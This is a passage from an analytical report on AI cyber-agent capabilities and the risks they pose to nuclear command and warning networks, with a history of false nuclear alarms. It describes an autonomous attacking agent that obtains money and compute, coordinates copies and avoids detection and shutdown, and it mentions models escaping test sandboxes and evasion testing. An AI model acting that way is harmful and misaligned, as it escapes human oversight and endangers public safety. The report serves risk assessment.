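The estimate has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 100 million in the cyber ranges. The lower limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. But leaving out any one model changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

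Results from software engineering, a broader but related skill, show a similar trend. Using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, AISI calculated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.2 months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and reports that public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate.

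### What a defended network adds

AISI's ranges have no defenders or security software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Each attack also starts with the model already inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

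People and monitoring software watch a defended network for unusual activity, and a single conspicuous step can end an attack. Small risks of detection add up over a long attack. If an intruder has an independent 95 per cent chance of escaping notice at each of 32 steps, the chance of completing all 32 unnoticed is about 19 per cent (0.95³²).

Agents make it cheap for attackers to try again after a failure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run on a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But defenders who notice a failed attempt can close the opening and watch more closely for the next attempt, and a simulation without defenders does not capture this.

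Some tests measure how well a model avoids detection. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100 per cent on short simulated network attacks. On longer attacks with many stages, the average was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it rose only from 51 to 52 per cent.

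The consultancy Booz Allen went further and tested models against a defended network, from first access to full administrator control. It scored them using the network's logs rather than the models' own claims. Claude Mythos scored 80, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. That score combines progress through the network with an exercise in finding software flaws, so it does not measure how often the model took full control. The result is still a reason not to assume that having some defence is enough to stop an agent, and GAO's review showed that military defences can be weak too.

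### Well-protected software and the newest models

OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest rating and one that none of its earlier models received. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, mainly describes the ability to find and exploit flaws, so the rating does not establish that Astra could run a whole campaign against a well-defended network.

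OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a widely used browser and a protected operating system. They supplied the goal, the source code and standard research tools, and stepped in only for safety and to check results. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual safeguards. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. On the operating system, it turned limited access into greater control within 12 hours.

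Astra's results look less dramatic in Irregular's tests, which used 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

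OpenAI's finding that Astra broke into hardened software seems to contradict this. However, the targets were different, and OpenAI's test may have involved more effort, since its experts let a large team of agents work on a single product for more than a day. Together, the results suggest that strong protection still defeats most attempts, but that an attacker with a lot of time and computing power can sometimes get through.

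Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Claude Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic described version 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Version 5.2 followed in November, and Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it was better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from closed test environments.

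High scores on older tests are becoming a less reliable measure of what such models can do. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it recalled from training. When OpenAI repeated the test with flaws disclosed after the training data cutoff, Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

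Tests can also understate a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on many early tests. This hid how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at turning flaws into working attacks.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

An agent that finds a flaw in widely used software has a possible way into every network that runs it, until each network's owner installs a fix. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities entered public records between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, according to the technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

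The number of recorded flaws has doubled, while the share that attackers use has stayed near 1.4 per cent. Most new flaws never feature in an attack, but attackers now use about twice as many as before.

Developers have not fixed flaws as fast as AI has found them. When Anthropic described its early work with Mythos Preview, developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company's public list showed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people responsible for the software, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. The rate should rise, because some of the reports were recent and careful developers test a repair before they release it.

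AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, discovered an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, and HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack, which experts had not found in two years of reviewing HAWK, effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

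HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No working system had ever used it, so the attack involved no break-in and put nobody's messages at risk. But the attack shows that an agent can find a serious weakness in something specialists have examined closely, so a long record of review is now less reassuring.

### What defenders gain from the same models

AI agents that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. After testing Astra, OpenAI had the model write reports and fixes for the flaws it had discovered, and passed the findings to the developers concerned. Defenders have some advantages because they can give an agent the full source code, search without hiding, and fix a weakness before any attacker knows of it.

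Developers can also offer these benefits without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes security products that give customers only a repair or an alert from Mythos 5. A customer who receives only a finished repair has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack.

This head start is short. In AISI's cyber tests in mid-2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step network. A full-length run cost about $46. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.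 Its joint assessment with its American counterpart found that the newer Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models.

Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer watch for misuse, withdraw access or reliably keep safeguards in place. Defenders therefore have only months to find and fix the weaknesses that today's closed models can discover. That time is of little use to an organisation that leaves known weaknesses unfixed, as one weapon programme in GAO's review did, even if it has good tools for finding more.

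### When might a fully autonomous attacker arrive?

A March 2026 report introduced the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for an AI system that can run long, complex cyber operations against well-defended networks without human oversight. At a minimum, a HACCA could match ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on one operation, roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal gang. It would also have to keep itself running by obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies, and avoiding detection and shutdown.

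The March report estimated that HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. Its rough target was an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert a month, or about 192 hours. The dates come from the number of times the time horizon would have to double to reach that target. For cyber tasks, the starting horizon was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours, which is 144 times as long, takes about 7.2 doublings, or until spring 2030 at 8 months per doubling. For software tasks, the starting horizon was longer, and the resulting date was late 2028.

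Both growth rates are out of date. Repeating the calculation with the newer measurements makes the date about two years earlier for cyber tasks and about one year earlier for software tasks.

| Measurement | Starting time horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, March report | 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Software tasks, March report | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
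| Cyber tasks, AISI's February rate | 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Software tasks, METR in November | 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 |

The new dates are only rough guides. AISI measured its 4.7-month doubling time at 80 per cent reliability, whereas the starting horizon is for 50 per cent, and METR's 27 hours comes from a newer and harder set of tasks than the figure used in the March report. The steady rate of doubling is also an assumption. The target may be too low, because a 50 per cent chance of success is little use for a step that an intruder can attempt only once. In the March report, the best model considered had a time horizon of more than six hours on software tasks, but this fell to 55 minutes when the required reliability was raised to 80 per cent.

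The March report's description of agents is also out of date. It stated that AI could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks from start to finish because it was poor at long-term planning and at recovering from errors. A month later, Mythos Preview took over AISI's 32-step network, and by September Astra had completed 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once. Agents' planning and technical skills have advanced faster than the estimate implied.

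There is less evidence of progress on the rest of the definition. Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on evasion, and no published test has required an agent to stay hidden in a well-defended network for months while paying for its own computers. According to the March report, a full HACCA must wait for whichever of its skills develops most slowly. If that skill is stealth, 2028 remains a reasonable guess for a full HACCA, even though agents may have the technical skill in 2027.

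A government can use AI agents to try to break into a rival's military network before a full HACCA exists, because its own staff can choose the target, supply the computers, and restart an agent that fails or gets caught. Anthropic described much the same division of labour in the 2025 espionage campaign, and the available agents have improved a great deal since.

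## Does that skill carry over to isolated military networks?

The skill probably carries over only in part. As of early December 2026, there is no public case of an AI agent entering a nuclear command or early-warning network, and nobody has published a test on a realistic copy of one. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred, partly because a state might discover an attack only when it tried to launch its weapons and could not (Acton, 2020, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*). The answer therefore depends on how nuclear networks differ from the company networks in the published tests, and on how long those differences will last.

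### Why the present networks are hard to enter

General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February 2019 that one advantage of the nuclear command system's age was that "the cyber threats are actually fairly minimal". He said he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in his 27 months in command. Military networks in general faced thousands or even millions of attacks a day, he said, but he counted any unknown attempt to get in, including by people who were just curious. He said the nuclear side was much more secure because much of it was "closed off to the world".

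Breaking Defense (2021) reported that Hyten's successor, Admiral Charles Richard, was also confident and cited the system's isolation and many backups. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*, an Air Force study had judged the Minuteman missiles' command and control invulnerable, though the service closed possible gaps in supporting systems.

Air gaps provide part of the isolation by physically separating a network from the internet and other outside networks. An agent can try to enter a company's network over the internet from anywhere in the world, but it cannot reach an air-gapped network that way.

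The equipment is also unusual. Parts of the American system date from the 1960s, and Hyten once called it "robust, resilient, and ancient", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*. He told the senators that he could not effectively explain its reliability because its builders had used different pathways and structures fifty years earlier. An outsider would know far less, because the Air Force keeps the missiles' susceptibility to cyberattack secret, as Borja notes, and an AI model cannot learn from unpublished manuals.

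An intruder who got into one command system would still face the others. Acton thinks every nuclear-armed state probably has several that can partly replace one another, and that a cyberattack would work better on some than on others. To Acton, a permanent "kill switch" for all of them seems fanciful, and the best realistic result is more like a "pause button", because a state with enough time could find a way to launch without the affected electronics. Human procedures add another barrier. In the American missile force, the president's authorisation code reportedly exists only in physical form, not on any computer. Borja discusses several kinds of weakness in that force and concludes that none would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile.

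Attackers also have little chance to rehearse. They have to tailor sophisticated malicious software to each target, and defenders who discover it can remove it and close the opening. Attackers can practise on a simulation, but Acton points out that a simulation is only as good as their intelligence about the real network. The agents that took over simulated company networks could fail and start again without losing anything.

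Three Russian experts, one a former general in the country's missile forces, reached a similar conclusion about strategic command systems. In a 2017 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote that these systems are isolated and highly protected, and so "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". They were less confident about communications with satellites, including early-warning satellites.

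Hyten and Richard's statements deserve some weight because they could see classified assessments and had a reason to stress the system's weaknesses, since they were asking Congress for money to replace it. But commanders also have a reason to reassure, because deterrence depends on other countries believing that the system works. And 27 months without losing contact is evidence of reliability, not of resistance to a skilled attacker. The Russian experts had less information. They admitted that secrecy made it impossible to say anything "even remotely specific" about how cyber weapons might affect nuclear escalation, so their confidence seems to rest on the isolation itself.

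### How far isolation and age can be trusted

Acton agrees that nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but warns that an air gap does not guarantee security. Malicious software has reached isolated networks before. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose computers were not connected to the internet. In 2008, malicious software infected secret and top-secret systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, probably because an authorised user broke a rule, according to Borja.

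No public evidence links either case to a nuclear command network, and Stuxnet took state resources to build. Still, both cases suggest that an air gap protects a network only as long as everyone who works on it follows the rules.

Borja also argues that age alone does not make equipment secure. American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks in 2016, and generals have cited such technology as a protection against hackers. Borja accepts that old technology makes an attacker's work harder, but points out that criminals were already spreading ransomware in 1989. The designers of older networks also could not plan for threats that did not yet exist.

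Most old systems have also been updated since they were built. Pentagon testers examined some that were several decades old and widely believed to be safe from modern cyberattacks. They found updates that were not part of the original design or security plan and that could expose the systems to attack. The testers did not say whether any of these systems were nuclear, but the finding weakens any argument that a system is safe just because it is old.

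Crews cannot take missiles on constant alert out of service whenever a supplier issues a fix. The Air Force plans maintenance weeks or months ahead, partly because commanders may need to assign a missile's target to another missile during the work. Borja therefore expects known flaws to last longer in weapons than in ordinary computers. An intruder may need more time to understand old and unusual equipment, but slow repairs may also provide that time.

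### What modernisation changes

Hyten's reassurance applied only to the system of the time. At the same hearing, he said that the United States would have to replace it in about a decade (around 2029). The difficulty was finding a replacement that worked just as well with modern technology and modern cyber threats. When a senator remarked that new space-based sensors for tracking missiles would all be at risk of cyber interference, Hyten agreed and called this "the big challenge of the day". Richard, who was also confident in the existing system, said in 2021 that he had to move it out of its "legacy modes of operation" to keep up with the threat.

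The replacement is under way. In 2025 the military moved from communications satellites designed in the 1980s to the newer Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, according to *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026). A new land-based missile, Sentinel, should enter service in the early 2030s with its own command and control equipment. Gebara, the Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy, told Congress that advanced cybersecurity programmes would protect the "new digital infrastructure".

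Hays expects the change from analogue to digital equipment to make the network faster and more resilient, but also to create new vulnerabilities. The commander of STRATCOM leads the work, but Hays finds that several other organisations still hold too many of the responsibilities, which makes the parts harder to integrate.

Modernisation is also likely to bring in more commercial components. These are cheaper and often more capable than custom-built ones. But Borja warns that they usually come with little documentation of their design or safety standards, and that their makers may design, produce and assemble them in different countries. Commercial components also share flaws with civilian products. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of weaknesses in almost all modern processors. Manufacturers issued many software patches, but none completely solved the problem, and the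 manufacturers could not replace the chips already in laptops and servers worldwide.

For AI agents, the use of commercial parts may matter more than the switch to digital equipment. Agents have developed their skills on ordinary software, so each ordinary component in a nuclear network reduces what an intruder has to learn.

New equipment is not necessarily weaker overall. Borja calls the design stage the best time to build in security. He cites a 2012 survey which found that most errors in safety-critical software arise during design, but developers usually discover them later, when they cost more to fix. A well-designed replacement could therefore be safer than an old network with decades of additions. Its designers can also use AI to look for flaws before the system enters service.

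Connections to other networks are harder to avoid. According to Hays, the new nuclear systems have to fit in with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon project to link sensors and forces across the armed services and with allies. They also have to fit in with a "hybrid" space architecture of government and commercial satellites. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Even a government that tried to keep its nuclear networks separate would probably have some points where they connected to other networks.

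### Worries in Russia and China

Commercial satellites are a particular concern in China. Fudan University scholar Jiang (2026) argues in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has blurred the line between space security and cybersecurity, and that attacks on satellite systems could compromise nuclear command. Jiang accepts that large constellations make American space systems more resilient, and does not identify any nuclear command system that depends on Starlink.

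Some Russian analysts are also more worried than Arbatov and his co-authors. In 2016 Sergey Rogov, whom Acton describes as an influential scholar, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces, because they might paralyse an entire command system. News reports in 2014 said that Russia was creating cyber-defence units for its nuclear forces, which suggests that its military did not think isolation was enough. Acton also quotes two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware of possible weaknesses in their country's nuclear command system.

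Jiang reasonably extends the worry to AI agents, writing that "we don't really understand" how disruptive they will be. Jiang also claims that Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign shows traditional defences to be completely inadequate against agents. The report does not support so strong a conclusion, since most of the attempted intrusions failed, and Jiang acknowledges that public analysis of the technical details is still insufficient. These Russian and Chinese statements show that experts in both countries doubt their own side's protection, but they do not establish how secure any particular network is.

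### The shape of the network

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the danger depends more on how a network's parts connect than on whether the network is old or new. Schneider, who directs war games and crisis simulations at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, starts from a trade-off in network theory. A network with a few large hubs and few routes between them is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network of many small nodes with many routes can keep working after losing several nodes, as the internet does, but it costs more and is harder to control.

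Schneider then asks whether the nuclear network is separate from the conventional one. The combinations lead to different risks.

| Structure | Separate from conventional forces | Shared with conventional forces |
|---|---|---|
| Few large hubs, few routes | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use |
| Many small nodes, many routes | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |

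An attacker is more tempted to use nuclear weapons deliberately when it feels sure it can disable the other side's network for long enough to gain from striking first. If the network's hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy may attack them in a conventional war without meaning to threaten nuclear weapons. A large, complicated network can make an attacker less sure of the result, but it may also make the operators less sure of what is happening. They might then misunderstand an order, or a safety mechanism might fail, and a weapon could be used without anyone having chosen to use it.

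Separating nuclear from conventional networks makes an attack less likely to spread by mistake, but it also makes an attacker more certain about which network it is attacking. Only combining separation with many alternative routes avoids both problems, and few governments will want to pay for that throughout their nuclear forces.

Modern warning networks combine features from both rows of the table. They draw on many more sensors than Cold War networks did, so losing one matters less, but they bring the data together in fewer places. Schneider considers most cyberattacks on nuclear forces very difficult, because an attacker would need a separate effort for each type of equipment and often physical access. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attacks would make people doubt the information in front of them rather than destroy anything.

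Schneider derives these hypotheses from network theory and public descriptions of nuclear forces. No real crisis has tested them, and the exact layout of the networks is secret. They are still useful for judging AI because they separate whether an intruder could get in from what would happen if it did.

### Which barriers would better AI lower?

AI most clearly lowers the cost of labour. A force with many different systems is safer partly because an attacker has to pay for a separate effort against each one, and that protection was stronger when every effort needed its own team of specialists. Agents have made attempts on simulated company networks cheap. Attacking a real military target would cost much more, but that cost is falling too. Variety would still help stop one successful intrusion from affecting every system.

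Better AI also reduces attackers' need for rare expertise. An agent has completed a test on simulated industrial equipment, so unfamiliar machinery is a weaker defence than it was. But no published test has used the kind of equipment found in a missile warning centre, so it is unclear how far the improvement carries over to those systems.

A skilled agent may still lack knowledge of its target. OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of the products it broke into. Only a few governments and their contractors have the equivalent for a nuclear command network. An agent can learn a good deal by examining a system it has already entered, but it cannot deduce the details of a secret system from general ability. Spying could supply some of those details, and agents already do much of the routine work of spying on ordinary networks. Secrecy therefore remains a barrier, though AI might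 weaken it over time.

The Defense Science Board assumed that the most capable attackers might prepare for years. Agents can shorten the analysis and programming involved, but they can do little to shorten the wait for an opportunity to get close to the equipment.

Better software does less to overcome physical separation than any other barrier. Separation also limits what an agent could do after an intrusion. The strongest models run on large computers in data centres, and a network without outside connections would cut an agent off from those computers and from any people directing it. In the published tests, agents had continuous access to their models and could use a lot of computing power on each attempt, so the results are weak evidence about intrusions where neither is available.

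AI cannot replace a proper rehearsal either. An agent might help build a more detailed simulation of a target, but the attacker would have no safe way to check it against the real network. An agent also cannot interfere with some human procedures. For example, it cannot alter a code that exists only on a card or in a safe, or stop a crew from asking for confirmation by another route.

These limits affect attackers unequally. A state that already has spies, money and years of intelligence about a rival's forces could use AI to get more out of those resources. A criminal or terrorist group with an equally good agent would still lack access to the equipment and knowledge of how it works. Better AI therefore probably helps strong states more than small groups, at least against isolated networks.

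The barriers will also change as the equipment does. Hyten expected the old system to last until about 2029, and a fully autonomous attacker might be feasible around 2028. The Air Force has to keep its current systems running while it installs replacements, so old and new equipment will be in use together in the years when such attacks may become feasible.

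## How could a false warning lead towards nuclear war?

A leader might believe a false warning and order a launch. Even without a launch order, armed forces might take precautions that the other side notices and answers with its own. No false warning has led to a launch, but several have sent nuclear bomber crews running to their aircraft. All the publicly known cases came from faults, mistakes or natural causes rather than intrusions, so they are better evidence of how people react to false data than of what an intruder could achieve.

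Warning satellites often pick up heat from sources other than missiles, but most false indications go no further than the duty officers. In 1979, American command posts held 1,544 routine conference calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

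If the doubt persists, officers call a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The senators listed four of these conferences from 1979 and 1980. One followed a Soviet training launch, one came after a radar misread an old rocket body falling from orbit, and computer or communications failures caused the other two. The highest level, a missile attack conference, includes the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980.

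### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The false attack appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

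The Air Force put missile crews on heightened alert, sent bomber crews to their planes and launched at least ten fighters. The president's airborne command post took off without the president. The alert ended when officers established that the satellites and radars themselves had detected no attack.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulation somehow got onto the live displays. Newspapers had incorrectly reported that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

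Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert as it happened or Moscow learned of it from the press.

The best-known part of the story, the calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, may have happened on a different night. Former defense secretary Robert Gates wrote in a memoir that an aide woke Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely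 because the fault that night filled the screens with twos and zeros, which fits the figure of 2,200.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:25 that morning, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. The display then cleared, and the crews switched off their engines but stayed on board.

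The displays soon showed more missiles. SAC's showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31, and the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles at 2:37. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from declassified accounts, which disagree on several details. In one account, a display listed 220 missiles as having already hit their targets.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts.

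Even so, officers kept following the procedures the warning had triggered after they had stopped believing it. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. This set off further precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first reading. The senators accepted that the officer had called it to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig considers this far too generous and sees no good reason why the episode did not end much earlier.

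The cause was a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD could not see this because it had no display of its own outgoing messages.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its conference.

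NORAD then removed the missile numbers from its test message and installed a display showing what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's figures against data directly from the sensors before alerting crews. GAO later put the cost of the repairs and related changes at over $16 million.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since starting the engines was a modest precaution and an attack would have required many further steps. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because SAC was a long way from dropping a bomb but had acted before anyone had properly checked the warning.

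Officials can also reverse a precaution more easily than they can explain it to a rival, who sees the aircraft but doesn't know that a faulty chip caused the alert. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might react to signs of an American alert and start a chain reaction. One unnamed official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Stanford professor Scott Sagan, who studied the false alarms, argued that officials might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

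### Soviet satellites, a Norwegian rocket and a Hawaiian text message

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very poor, as Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month and NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked satellite warnings, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

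Petrov expected any American attack to be massive and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite had probably mistaken sunlight for rocket exhaust. The satellite, the sun and an American missile base in Montana were in line, and high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently started using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that one reflection could not mislead both.

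Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate the danger. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. But Petrov made the right decision under pressure, without knowing what the people above him would do.

In January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its size, speed and path resembled those of a missile. The scientists had notified about thirty countries, including Russia, but according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when the crews saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

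President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time, and a former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such claims with much calmer Russian accounts. Podvig told the site that the alarm probably did not reach Yeltsin, and found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10. His view fits what is known of Russian procedure, though it contradicts Yeltsin's account.

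Unlike the other cases, the 1995 case involved a real rocket. A second, independent sensor would have confirmed that it was flying, but sensors can't show why someone launched a rocket. A telephone call explaining the launch to the radar crews would have helped more than another radar.

On 13 January 2018, when tensions with North Korea were high, people across Hawaii received an official phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No sensor was involved, and the employee who sent the alert later claimed to have mistaken an exercise for a real attack, according to the Federal Communications Commission. The military quickly confirmed that there was no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. The alert went to the public, not up the military chain of command, so it could hardly have caused a launch, but it showed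 that withdrawing a false warning can take much longer than sending one.

### What the accidents imply for a spoofed warning

These cases show that false data can reach several command centres at once and that crews may act on it within minutes. The 1979 data looked realistic because programmers had designed it to imitate an attack. An intruder who put a false attack on the same screens could presumably have provoked the same precautions.

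The accidents are weaker evidence about whether people would recognise a deliberate deception. The false alarm of June 1980 looked wrong because the missile counts changed at random, and the one in 1983 because it showed too few missiles. Anyone faking an attack would try to avoid such obvious errors, so officers could not count on finding them. Checking the sensors directly is a more promising defence, because it exposed the realistic false alarm of 1979 as well as the nonsensical one of 1980.

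Five cases are also too few to show that human judgement is reliable. None happened during a direct military clash between nuclear powers, when officers would have had more reason to believe the warning. The list was also likely to include only false warnings that did not lead to nuclear war, because few people would be left to study one that did.

Stuxnet is the best public proof that a cyberattack can mislead trained operators. While it damaged Iranian centrifuges, the operators' screens showed normal readings, so they had little reason to suspect an attack, and the sabotage continued for months.

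Stuxnet hid a real problem, which is closer to hiding a missile launch than to faking one. A fake attack would also be harder to sustain, because within minutes other sensors would fail to confirm it, and after about half an hour no missiles would have landed. A spoofed warning is therefore most dangerous if someone acts on it before this evidence arrives.

### How much should a leader believe an alarm?

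Real attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms from even a very good sensor can be false. The numbers in the following example are invented, and the real ones are secret or unknown.

Suppose that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that an attack is under way on 1 in 100,000 occasions. In ten million occasions, there would be 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. On the other 9,999,900 occasions, it would give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,099 alarms would be genuine, so the chance that any one alarm is genuine is about 1 per cent.

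With a second sensor that is equally good and completely independent, both sensors detect about 98 of the 100 real attacks (0.99 × 0.99). Both give a false alarm on the same occasion only once in a million, or about ten times in all. When both sound the alarm, the attack is real in about 98 of 108 cases, or 91 per cent.

That result depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose a shared cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off both alarms. This adds about 1,000 double false alarms to the original ten. Of about 1,108 double alarms, 98 are genuine, so the chance that a double alarm signals an attack falls to about 9 per cent.

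The final case again uses a single sensor, but in a crisis in which leaders already think there is a 1 in 100 chance that an attack is under way. Ten million such occasions would include 100,000 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99,000 of them. It would also give about 9,900 false alarms. After a single alarm, the chance of an attack would therefore be about 91 per cent.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
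|---|---|---|
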